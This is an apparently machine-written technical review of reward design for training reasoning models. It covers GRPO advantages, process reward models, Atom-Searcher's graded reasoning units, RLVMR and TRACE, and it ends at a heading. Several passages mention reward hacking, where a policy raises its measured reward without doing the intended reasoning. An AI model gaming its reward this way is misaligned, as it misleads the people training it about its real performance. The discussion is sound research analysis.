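# Rewarding Learned Reasoning Units: What Auxiliary Reward Models Can and Cannot Calibrate

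## How reward shapes a reasoning model, and why a second reward is added

Much of large language models' skill at mathematics, programming and research comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and training updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward usually depends on the final answer alone. Some methods add a second reward for the reasoning that led to the answer. They divide the reasoning into functional units, which are stretches of text that each serve a purpose such as planning, reflection or verification, and have another model grade the units. Which problems these grades can fix depends on where the answer reward goes wrong.

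### From prompt to reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including its reasoning, any tool calls and the answer. The reasoning is called a chain of thought and consists of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Researchers first elicited these steps with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". Reinforcement learning now shapes them through training.

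When a program can check the answer, the scoring rule is simple. In an example from Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a model has to add up the primes below 20. A few lines of code extract the number from the response and return a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the checker runs the model's function on test inputs with known outputs. Training samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the parameters to make the correct answers more likely, and returns to the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times. This kind of reward is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer, so no part of training checks the reasoning that led to it.

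Even this limited signal can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described a model trained only with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought also grew longer and began to include checks and new attempts, though neither was directly rewarded. Developers still choose this kind of reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the Mellum 2 team avoided a separate reward model because its noise could dominate the training signal.

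### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy question almost every rollout earns it. The training algorithm needs a baseline. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), gets one from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) DeepSeek dropped that network. Its replacement, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples a group of rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. For rollout i with reward rᵢ, the group-relative advantage is

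Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If only the first of four rollouts gets the answer right, the mean reward is 0.25, so the correct rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each incorrect one is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is 0.433 under the population convention, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four, and 0.5 under the sample convention, which divides it by three.

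| Rollout | Outcome reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage, population convention | Advantage, sample convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.50 |

*DeepSeekMath* does not specify the convention, and *OR Else* (2026) lists it with group size and reward diversity as factors that affect the estimate. The choice rescales all four advantages by the same factor, so the success's advantage is still three times as large in magnitude as each failure's. In a group of 16, the two conventions differ by only about 3%. This report uses the population figures from here on.

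The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update. GRPO raises the probability of every token in the first rollout with a weight of 1.73, and lowers it for every token in the other three with a weight of 0.58. Clipping limits how far one update can go, and a penalty keeps the policy near a reference version of itself.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rare results get large advantages. One success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87, and one failure among 16 gets −3.87. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. When a group is tied, with all rollouts succeeding or all failing, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group gives the policy no signal about the task. (A tiny constant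 in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

### Two complaints against outcome rewards

In *Atom-Searcher*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to training on outcome rewards alone because these rewards are sparse and assign credit too coarsely. Their method trains a model to answer questions by searching the web, and adds a score for reasoning units to the outcome reward.

The reward is sparse because a long rollout yields only one number, at the end. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME problems, and about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns for agents in one software-engineering setup. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information about all of that, and on hard tasks it often carries none. If the policy solves a task in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains no success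 about 85% of the time, so every rollout in the group gets a reward of 0, even if one contains a plan that nearly worked.

The coarseness is a failure of credit assignment, the task of working out which tokens, steps or tool calls caused a result. GRPO does not attempt this within a rollout and gives every token the rollout's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* defined GRPO this way, and *SAEPO* (2026) still traces the credit-assignment bottleneck to giving every token the same value. *ProbePO* (2026) offers one remedy, which moves credit between the tokens of a rollout while keeping their average advantage at its GRPO value. Zhang gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then dozens of correct moves, all of which receive the same penalty as the wrong call.

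An algebra problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this effect. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model's solution lets x be the numerator, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, cross-multiplies to 5x = 2(3x − 7), and expands that to 5x = 6x − 14. All five lines are correct. Suppose the sixth line gives x = 7 instead of x = 14. The outcome reward is then 0. If this rollout is one of the three failures in the group above, every token in the five correct lines gets −0.58, the same as each token in the wrong line. Averaging over many rollouts may partly correct this, since the same lines also appear in successful rollouts.

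Many of the failed solutions in the data that Lightman and colleagues collected began with correct steps. In the main phase of labelling, only 13.2% of the solutions ended in a correct answer, yet the human labellers marked 74.1% of the steps as correct. The second figure is not a general rate, because the labellers stopped at the first error, which left later steps uncounted, and the researchers had deliberately picked wrong solutions that looked convincing.

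Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad reasoning. A rollout can reach the right answer through a lucky guess or two mistakes that cancel, and every token of the bad reasoning then gets a positive advantage. Lightman and colleagues note that models trained on outcomes regularly reach right answers this way in logical reasoning. Deng and colleagues use the term "gradient conflicts" to describe how training discourages useful reasoning when the answer is wrong and reinforces harmful reasoning when the answer is right.

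### Scoring the steps

The natural remedy is to score the reasoning itself. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give a complete response one score, from process reward models, which score each step in light of the steps before it. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known early case for process reward models. They had human labellers mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, then trained a model to predict the labels. They multiplied the model's probabilities that each step was correct to get the probability that the whole solution was free of error.

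The researchers then let this model pick the best of many candidate solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a held-out set of competition mathematics problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote among the candidates. They tested only selection, keeping the model that wrote the solutions fixed rather than training it on the step scores.

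Training on step scores is a harder test, because the policy adapts to whatever the scorer rates highly. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO that trains on step scores. A process reward model scores the end of each step, the algorithm normalizes all the step scores in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its step onwards. Early and late tokens in a response can therefore receive different advantages.

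A year later, DeepSeek left process reward models out of DeepSeek-R1, and its researchers gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, they held that a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, and that retraining the scorer takes more compute and complicates training. They added that their failures do not show the approach to be unworkable, and acknowledged that process reward models are good at reranking finished answers.

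Work on the idea has since revived. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, catalogue dozens of systems for mathematics, code, robotics and software agents. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame most of the reward hacking on adding up future step rewards, which draws the policy towards steps with high scores, and they replace the sum with a minimum. DeepSeek returned to the problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), where a trained verifier examines whole proofs, so the reward no longer depends only on the final answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outcome rewards to train a model that checks steps. Zhang's survey includes 69 papers on credit assignment and closely related techniques from January 2024 to July 2026.

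Despite much research, it is still not settled whether step scores help in training. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selecting and searching for answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Outcome rewards sometimes do better there, and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

Given that record, it makes sense to keep the answer check and add a second reward, as Deng and colleagues do. The check is coarse but hard to exploit. A model's grade for the reasoning is easier to exploit, but it can separate rollouts that the check scores alike. If two rollouts both answer x = 7, the one with five sound lines can earn more than the one that began from the wrong equation.

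### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Deng and colleagues describe their score for reasoning units as "an auxiliary signal to calibrate the outcome reward". They use "calibrate" to mean "correct", not in its established statistical sense. The outcome reward gives the reasoning in a rollout too much or too little credit, and the auxiliary score is supposed to move the total reward closer to what the reasoning deserves.

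Statistical calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, apply it to process reward models by treating the score of a partial solution as the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from there. They estimate the true probability by having the policy finish the same partial solution many times and taking the share of correct answers. They measure error with two standard metrics, the Brier score and the expected calibration error. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. To compute the expected calibration error, predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the gaps between the average prediction and the share of successes in each bin are averaged, weighted by bin size. If a process reward model gives ten partial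 solutions a score of 0.9 and six of them lead to a correct answer, the expected calibration error is 0.3 and the Brier score is 0.33.

Overconfidence of this kind is typical. Park and colleagues found that even leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, above all for weaker policies and for hard, unfamiliar problems. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports a similar bias, again larger on unfamiliar problems, and splits the error in two:

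score − success rate of the new policy = (score − success rate of the old policy) + (success rate of the old policy − success rate of the new policy)

The old policy is the one whose attempts the scorer learned from. In reinforcement learning the policy changes with every update, so a score that matched the success rate at the start of training can stop matching it even though the scorer hasn't changed.

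Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scorer to be useful in GRPO training. If a scorer is perfectly accurate except that it adds 0.2 to every score, its probabilities are wrong, but GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the constant and leaves the advantages correct. Park and colleagues make a related point about picking the best of several answers, where only the order of the scores matters. A scorer that returns the dataset's average success rate for every input has zero expected calibration error on that dataset, but it corrects no credit because every rollout in a group receives the same score. Overestimation harms training when it is uneven, for instance when a scorer adds 0.2 to fluent reasoning and nothing to clumsy but sound reasoning.

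## Atom-Searcher: the method and its results

Atom-Searcher trains a 7-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching the web. Deng and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, call their functional units "atomic thoughts" and define each as the smallest coherent piece of reasoning that does a job within the whole. They argue that judging a model's reasoning means looking at its parts, just as learning a skilled footballer's kick means studying the adjustment of the step, the swing of the leg and the point of contact with the ball.

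Atom-Searcher builds on DeepResearcher, which learned the same task from outcome rewards alone. *DeepResearcher* (2025) describes a policy that starts from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and works in turns. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and then calls a tool to search the web or read a page. It gives a short answer after at most 10 tool calls. Training adjusts the probabilities of the policy's own words and skips the retrieved text. Atom-Searcher keeps this arrangement and mainly adds labelled units of reasoning and a second model that grades them.

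### Teaching the policy to write units

Deng and colleagues first teach the policy the format through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example rollouts. They wrote 10 seed prompt templates with two examples each, and each example contains 3 to 10 common units, such as planning or reflection. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model of the same family, used these templates to write about 1,000 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question), each with a different combination of units. The researchers paired the prompts with questions and search tools and had Qwen2.5-72B produce the rollouts.

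A majority vote during sampling served as quality control. Such a vote normally checks whether several attempts agree on the answer, so it would not catch a passage labelled "verification" that did not verify anything.

In the resulting 1,000 rollouts, all the reasoning consists of short passages, each enclosed in tags that name the unit. After fine-tuning, no rule restricts the policy to the names in the hand-written seeds. In that sense it forms its own units, although it learned to divide its reasoning this way from examples that a larger model generated from those seeds.

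### Grading the units

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, each training step uses 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, so each update uses 512 rollouts. Deng and colleagues then grade the units with Qwen3-30B-A3B as a reasoning reward model, which reasons in text before it gives a score. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* that the team used it "without training", so everything specific to the task comes from the prompt.

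The appendix to the Atom-Searcher paper includes the scorer's prompt. After some background on the tags, the prompt describes the scorer as a superintelligent expert, more capable than the agent under review. The scorer has to explain what each kind of unit means, write its own rubric for good and poor performance, work through the evaluation step by step, and return a score between −3 and 5 for each kind. It is given the rollout but no reference answer. Since the scorer writes a new rubric for every rollout, a 3 for planning in one rollout may not mean the same as a 3 for planning in another, yet GRPO compares these scores within a group.

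The output format also makes the scores less precise. The scorer returns a list of entries, each with a unit's name and score, such as a 0 for planning. A rollout with three turns may contain three separate planning passages, but the format has one natural place for a planning score, so repeated units of the same kind seem to share a score.

An aggregation function then combines the grades into one number for the whole rollout. Deng and colleagues don't specify the function, but suggest a simple average or a weighted scheme. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it treats an excellent plan and a careless reflection in the same rollout alike. The grades can therefore change how a rollout ranks against others, but not how credit is divided within it.

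### The combined reward

The unit score enters the reward with a weight that falls in a straight line during training. With T as the current training step and Tmax as the last one,

weight = 0.5 × (1 − T/Tmax)

reward = weight × unit score + (1 − weight) × F1, if the format is correct

reward = −1, if the format is incorrect

The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 halfway through and 0 at the end. Deng and colleagues reason that an untrained policy seldom gets the full answer but can already produce useful pieces of reasoning, so early on the outcome reward gives many of those pieces too little credit. As the policy improves, good reasoning and right answers coincide more often, and the scorer's noise may then outweigh the benefit of its corrections. They did not test this schedule against a constant weight.

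F1 is the outcome reward, and it measures word overlap:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the policy's answer + words in the reference answer)

Suppose the reference answer is "Pratt & Whitney F100", which counts as three words once the software strips the punctuation. A policy that answers "F100" shares one word with it and gets 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5, although a human marker would probably accept the answer. The outcome reward here is therefore less strict than the all-or-nothing check in mathematics, and also less exact. It gives different scores to some rollouts that a strict check would score the same. Rollouts that share no words with the reference still all get 0.

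F1 runs from 0 to 1, while the unit grades run from −3 to 5, and Deng and colleagues mention no rescaling. If the grades are not rescaled, they can change the reward more than F1 can, even when the two are weighted equally. At the first training step, a rollout with a perfect answer and an average grade of 3 would earn 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. A rollout with a wrong answer and an average grade of 4 would also earn 2, because one extra grade point offsets the full difference in F1.

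The format penalty would also no longer be the lowest possible reward. At the start of training, a correctly formatted rollout with a wrong answer and grades of −3 throughout would earn −1.5, while a rollout with a broken format would earn −1. The correctly formatted rollout would continue to earn less for the first third of training. An unreported rescaling step would remove both effects.

Deng and colleagues also added a safeguard against entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, and a sharp early drop means the policy has stopped exploring. Their training program tracks the average entropy over a window of recent steps. When that average falls faster than a set threshold, the program raises the sampling temperature, which makes token choice more random, and resamples the batch.

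### The aircraft-engine question

To show how the two systems behave differently, Deng and colleagues asked both to name the engine of a General Dynamics aircraft of which more than 4,500 were built.

DeepResearcher searched once. The results mentioned the F-16 fighter and several engine types from the Pratt & Whitney F100 and General Electric F110 families. It picked the GE F110-GE-129 on the grounds that it is the engine most associated with large numbers of F-16s. Deng and colleagues mark this answer as wrong.

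Atom-Searcher generated the same four units in every turn: observation, hypothesis testing, risk analysis and action. In the first turn, it identified confusion between similar aircraft as the main danger in its risk analysis and planned a search in its action unit. After the search, it noted in its observation unit that the results pointed to the F-16. It then opened two Wikipedia pages, one on the F-16 and one on its variants. In the third turn, it chose the Pratt & Whitney F100, which Deng and colleagues mark as correct.

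The Atom-Searcher paper presents the example as evidence of deeper and more human-like reasoning. The second tool call is a real difference, since it brought in information that DeepResearcher never searched for. The reasoning units are less impressive. The second and third risk analyses both raise the possibility that another aircraft fits the description, then dismiss it without a further search. No unit addresses how to choose between two engine families for the same aircraft, which is where DeepResearcher went wrong. The last hypothesis unit only asserts that the F100 "fits the profile". In any case, a single example could not show that the units led to the right answer.

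Deng and colleagues also read the most frequent words in the test outputs as a sign of human-like thinking, but this evidence has a similar weakness. The five most common tokens for Atom-Searcher include "observation", "action", "hypothesis" and "risk", while those for DeepResearcher are "I", "search", "need", "find" and "from". The four Atom-Searcher words appear in its tags, so any policy that uses the tags in every turn would produce much the same list.

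### Seven benchmarks

Deng and colleagues tested the system on seven sets of questions with short answers. Four are in-domain, meaning the training questions come from the same collections. Of these, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA mostly need one web document per question, while HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA need facts from several. The other three, MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA, are out-of-domain. The table gives F1 as a percentage for DeepResearcher, for a version with a reward model but no units, and for the full system. The averages are recomputed from the individual scores.

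| Benchmark | DeepResearcher (outcome reward only) | Reward model, no units | Atom-Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 39.6 | 40.1 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 78.4 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| HotpotQA | 52.8 | 53.5 | 57.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.7 | 60.0 | 66.9 |
| **In-domain average** | **57.6** | **58.0** | **62.5** |
| MuSiQue | 27.1 | 25.7 | 27.6 |
| Bamboogle | 71.0 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| PopQA | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.3 |
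| **Out-of-domain average** | **48.9** | **48.3** | **49.5** |

Atom-Searcher beats DeepResearcher on all four in-domain sets, by 3.4 to 7.2 points. Out of domain, it gains 1.8 points on PopQA and 0.5 on MuSiQue, and loses 0.3 on Bamboogle. Deng and colleagues report average relative gains of 8.5% in-domain and 2.5% out-of-domain. The first figure agrees with their table, but the second should be about 1.4%, because 2.5% is the gain over the version without units.

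The in-domain gain of 4.9 points is too large to attribute to the random choice of questions, but the out-of-domain gain of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. Each benchmark contributes 512 randomly drawn questions, except Bamboogle, which has only 125. A score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of a benchmark average is at most 2.2 points for 512 questions and 4.5 for 125. If the two systems answered separate samples, the standard error of the difference between their averages is at most 1.6 points in-domain and 2.6 points out-of-domain.

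Deng and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so their results don't show how much scores vary between runs. Their DeepResearcher scores match the published ones to the decimal on all seven benchmarks, so they apparently copied those scores instead of retraining the baseline. DeepResearcher used 256 questions per training step, eight times as many as Atom-Searcher, and searched the live web some months earlier.

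In a later experiment, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on outcome rewards alone, with 32 questions per step, for *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*. Their run averaged 51.9 over the seven benchmarks, against 53.9 for the published DeepResearcher and 56.9 for Atom-Searcher. The 2-point gap between their run and DeepResearcher, which used the same kind of reward, gives some idea of how much the copied baseline could matter. That baseline did not necessarily favor Atom-Searcher, which leads DeepResearcher by 3 points but the later run by 5.

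Deng and colleagues report only F1, which they also trained on, so some of Atom-Searcher's gain may come from answers whose length and wording match the references better. *DeepResearcher* reports both F1 and how often another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers correct, and the two measures can rank systems differently. On NaturalQuestions, a rival system, Search-R1 (the version trained from a base model), has a higher F1 than DeepResearcher, 45.4 to 39.6, but DeepResearcher has more answers judged correct, 61.9% to 60.0%. DeepResearcher was also trained on F1 and had the same incentive to match the references, so this is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

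Atom-Searcher also writes longer responses than DeepResearcher, averaging 565 tokens compared with 176, or 3.2 times as many. A single stretch of reasoning grows from 55 to 143 tokens, and tool calls rise from 2.13 to 2.65 per question. Deng and colleagues count this as an advantage because the policy uses more computation at test time without any explicit reward for length. But it complicates the comparison, because more reasoning and more searches could raise accuracy whether or not the units do what their names suggest, and no version of DeepResearcher had the same budget.

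Even 565 tokens is short compared with the tens of thousands that reasoning models use on contest mathematics. Sparse reward is a smaller problem at this length, so success here is weak evidence about long tasks.

### What the ablation isolates

Deng and colleagues run an ablation, removing parts of the system to find out what each contributes. The table's three columns show the versions they compare. Adding the reward model without units raises the in-domain average from 57.6 to 58.0 and lowers the out-of-domain average from 48.9 to 48.3. Adding the units as well raises the averages to 62.5 in-domain and 49.5 out-of-domain. Deng and colleagues report a 6.1% in-domain gain from adding the units, but their scores give about 7.9%.

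Deng and colleagues ask why the same reward model achieves so little without units and so much with them. They "speculate" that the units provide "supervision anchors", labelled passages that direct the reward model's attention to the functional parts of the reasoning and so make its grades more informative. This is plausible, since grading a short passage against its stated purpose looks easier than grading a whole rollout. If they are right, the reward model should separate good reasoning from bad more accurately when the units are present. This could be tested, but they did not measure the reward model's accuracy in either condition.

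The version without units evidently also uses a different scoring prompt, since the appendix contains a second one for reasoning without tags. Under this prompt, the scorer grades search strategy, logical reasoning and answer accuracy, each from 0 to 5. The scorer sees the reference answer when grading accuracy, so a third of the auxiliary reward largely repeats what F1 already measures. Top marks for search strategy require techniques like multilingual queries and Boolean operators, which have little bearing on a question such as which engine an F-16 uses. The prompt's sample output lists missing clinical trials and an inconsistent dosage as faults, as if the prompt had been written for medical research. A poor rubric could explain the flat result even if anchors play no role.

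The flat result is uncertain because it depends on the copied baseline. The outcome-only run by Wang and colleagues averages 56.0 in-domain and 46.6 out-of-domain. Against that run, the reward model without units would have added about 2 points on each. This comparison uses single runs from two different papers, so it does not establish a benefit either, but it shows that the 0.4-point difference is weak evidence.

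The most important missing comparison is a policy that writes units but trains on outcome rewards alone. It would have the fine-tuning on 1,000 rollouts from a model ten times its size, the longer reasoning and the extra searches, but no grades for its units. An in-domain score around 62 would mean the reward model adds almost nothing, while a score near 58 would be strong evidence that the grades help. The published results don't show how much of the 4.5-point gain comes from grading the units and how much from learning to write them.

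Deng and colleagues also did not test a constant weight, so the results do not show whether the decay schedule helped. They did not test the method without its safeguard against entropy collapse either.

Fan and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the delivery company Meituan, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 55,600 rollouts. They then compared two versions of further reinforcement learning, one with only a rule-based outcome reward and one with an added score from a reward model. The reward model gives the complete rollout one grade, without dividing it into units. Adding this score at a constant weight of 0.3 improved results on 11 of 12 benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.8% on Bamboogle and from 32% to 41% on the web-search benchmark xbench.

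A reasoning reward model can evidently help without labelled units. Fan and colleagues' result most likely differs from Deng and colleagues' because Fan and colleagues trained their scorer for this task, first on 28,000 annotated examples and then with reinforcement learning on 90,000 more. Labelled units may still help an untrained scorer by substituting for that training.

### Harder tasks and a rival without a judge

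Fan and colleagues also published scores for Atom-Searcher on benchmarks that Deng and colleagues had not used. Atom-Searcher solved 18 of the 103 text-only tasks (17.5%) in GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants on tasks that take several steps of research and tool use. It solved none at the hardest level. It scored 27.9% on WebWalkerQA, which requires following links through websites, 10.0% on a 500-question part of the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and 21.0% on xbench. Fan and colleagues do not explain how they obtained these figures.

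Their best agent reached 43.7% on GAIA and 46.2% on WebWalkerQA, but little of its lead over Atom-Searcher is evidence about the unit reward. Their agents start from Qwen3-8B, a newer model than Atom-Searcher's Qwen2.5-7B. The agents have six tools, including a Python interpreter and a file reader, while Atom-Searcher learned to use a search engine and a page reader. They can also take up to 30 tool steps per question, while Atom-Searcher trained with at most 10. In this setup, Qwen3-8B without the extra training already scored slightly higher than Atom-Searcher on GAIA (21.4%) and WebWalkerQA (29.0%), though it scored much lower on xbench (9.0%).

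The older base model does not fully explain Atom-Searcher's results, since WebDancer, another web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, scores 31.0% on GAIA and 36.0% on WebWalkerQA in the same table. There is also no sign that Atom-Searcher's in-domain gain over DeepResearcher carries over to tasks of this kind. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that DeepResearcher scores 20.6% on GAIA, averaged over four runs with a standard error of 0.9 points. This does not show that Atom-Searcher is worse, because its score of 17.5% on 103 tasks has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and the two tests may differ in their tools and grading.

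Fan and colleagues' other table needs careful reading because it repeats Atom-Searcher's original F1 scores for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bamboogle and MuSiQue next to accuracies that a judge model assigned to their own agents. The two kinds of score can differ by more than 20 points for the same system, as the NaturalQuestions figures above show.

Within two months of Atom-Searcher, Wang and colleagues, a team that includes several of its developers, had tried a different kind of auxiliary reward that uses no external scorer. After each turn, their method computes the log-probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer, and the reward for the turn is the increase in that value. A search that finds the right page earns credit at once, even if the final answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues object to external reward models because of their cost and the bias they can introduce.

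With the same base model and batch size as Atom-Searcher, their method averaged 60.2 on the seven benchmarks. They cite Atom-Searcher but omit it from their results tables, where its average would be 56.9. The absence of a judge cannot explain the whole 3.3-point lead, because their method also assigns credit to each turn separately, whereas Atom-Searcher spreads one total reward over the whole rollout.

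## Where the units come from: fixed tags, seeded examples and clustering

A reward model can grade a planning passage only once the words that make up the planning have been identified. Atom-Searcher identifies them using examples that a larger model wrote from hand-made seeds, and the policy may then invent names of its own. Other methods give the policy a fixed list of tags, or skip names and group the sentences with a clustering algorithm. Fixing less by hand in advance lets the units fit the task better but makes their scores harder to check.

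### Tags with rules attached

*RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the most tightly specified scheme. It trains agents on long tasks in text-based simulations, and the policy marks each piece of its reasoning with a tag such as planning, exploration or reflection. A program then awards points to the tagged behaviour according to written rules, so no model judges the reasoning. Training adds these points to the outcome reward. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way completed 83.6% of the tasks in the hardest split, which contains only unseen tasks.

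That figure is hard to interpret without a policy trained on outcomes alone for comparison. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) provide one at a smaller size, 1.5 billion parameters. They tested it on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent reads descriptions and types commands. They also built a tag reward modelled on RLVMR's. The policy tags every action, and a string-matching rule scores each step by whether the action fits its tag. They averaged these scores over the first, middle and last third of the rollout, then took the plain average of the three results and the outcome reward. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

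| Reward | Familiar objects | New objects | New types of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6 | 71.1 | 29.7 |
| Plain average of outcome and tag scores | 88.1 | 85.4 | 30.5 |
| RLVMR | 89.1 | 87.9 | 56.3 |

On new types of task, RLVMR leads outcome-only training by 26.6 points. Cheng, Li and colleagues took the RLVMR row from the RLVMR paper and ran the other two themselves, so the results come from two separate sets of experiments. Still, the gap is far too large to be run-to-run variation, since the outcome-only result varied by only about 2 points between random seeds. The outcome-only policy also trained for 50% longer.

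The middle row is less encouraging. Tag scores, which check that an action fits its tag, added 11 to 14 points on the kinds of task that the policy had trained on, but only 0.8 points on new ones. The policy evidently learned good habits that barely transferred. The scores did contain useful information, because a formula that the researchers found by automated search, using the same ingredients, reached 65.0% on the new types of task. A sensible set of tags can therefore succeed or fail depending on how the reward is calculated from them.

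A fixed list of units also does not determine how often the policy uses each one. *MetaAct-RL* (Xi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of step: forward reasoning, critique and refinement. The researchers fine-tuned models on constructed examples that contain all three, then trained them with outcome rewards. Forward reasoning rose from 65.4% to 73.4% of steps, while critique fell from 31.9% to 25.4% and refinement from 2.7% to 1.2%. To reverse the drift, they added a length-based reward and started half of the rollouts just after a mistake, which raised critique to 37.2% and refinement to 8.8%. They also report that the trained models began to work by cases and divide problems into parts, neither of which is among the three defined kinds of step.

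### The elements of an argument

RLVMR's tags suit an agent that acts in a simulated world. For reasoning in general, *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) takes six labels from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of the parts of an everyday argument. Data support a claim, a warrant is the rule that justifies the step from data to claim, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier limits how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal names an exception. *TRACE* adds two more labels, monitoring and evaluation, from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people supervise their own thinking.

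The policy does not write these labels. Software splits finished reasoning into sentences, and a small classifier gives each sentence one or more of the eight labels. The classifier learned from about 100,000 sentences that GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had labelled. A set of rules then turns the sequence of labels into a number:

TRACE score = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity compares each sentence's labels with the closest match in a list of approved combinations. The score is the number of labels the two share, divided by the number of distinct labels across both. A sentence labelled only "claim" scores 1, while one labelled "claim" and "qualifier" scores 0.5 because it shares one of two labels with the approved combination "claim". Transition coherence rates the move from one sentence to the next, treating data to claim as good and monitoring to qualifier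 as bad.

Anyone can link a TRACE score to the sentences behind it, which is hard to do with a grade from a language model. But the scoring rules assume a view of good reasoning that some might dispute. For example, "The answer is probably 14" gets half the state validity of "The answer is 14", whether or not the doubt is justified.

The labels are also less reliable than their definitions suggest. Three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand and agreed only moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.672 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Measured against their labels, the classifier had an average F1 of 0.666, where F1 combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true labels that it finds. It did best on qualifiers, at 0.821, because words like "probably" make them easy to identify. It did worst on warrants, which are the inferences themselves and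 so the part of an argument that a reward for reasoning most needs to detect. Its F1 for warrants was 0.547, and it missed almost half of them.

Kim and Yang report a correlation of 0.74 between TRACE scores and accuracy, over 39 benchmarks and seven models. Much of this could arise because models tend to give both right answers and tidy arguments on easy benchmarks. The correlation can disappear within a single benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen Turbo answers 95% correctly and has the lowest TRACE score of the seven models, 0.550, while Kimi K2 Thinking answers 79% correctly and scores 0.667. GRPO compares rollouts for the same question, so a score that mostly tracks difficulty would not help it much.

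The better evidence is a training run on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Including TRACE in the reward raised performance 9.9% above the base model, a larger gain than from rewarding accuracy alone.

### Learned markers and seeded examples

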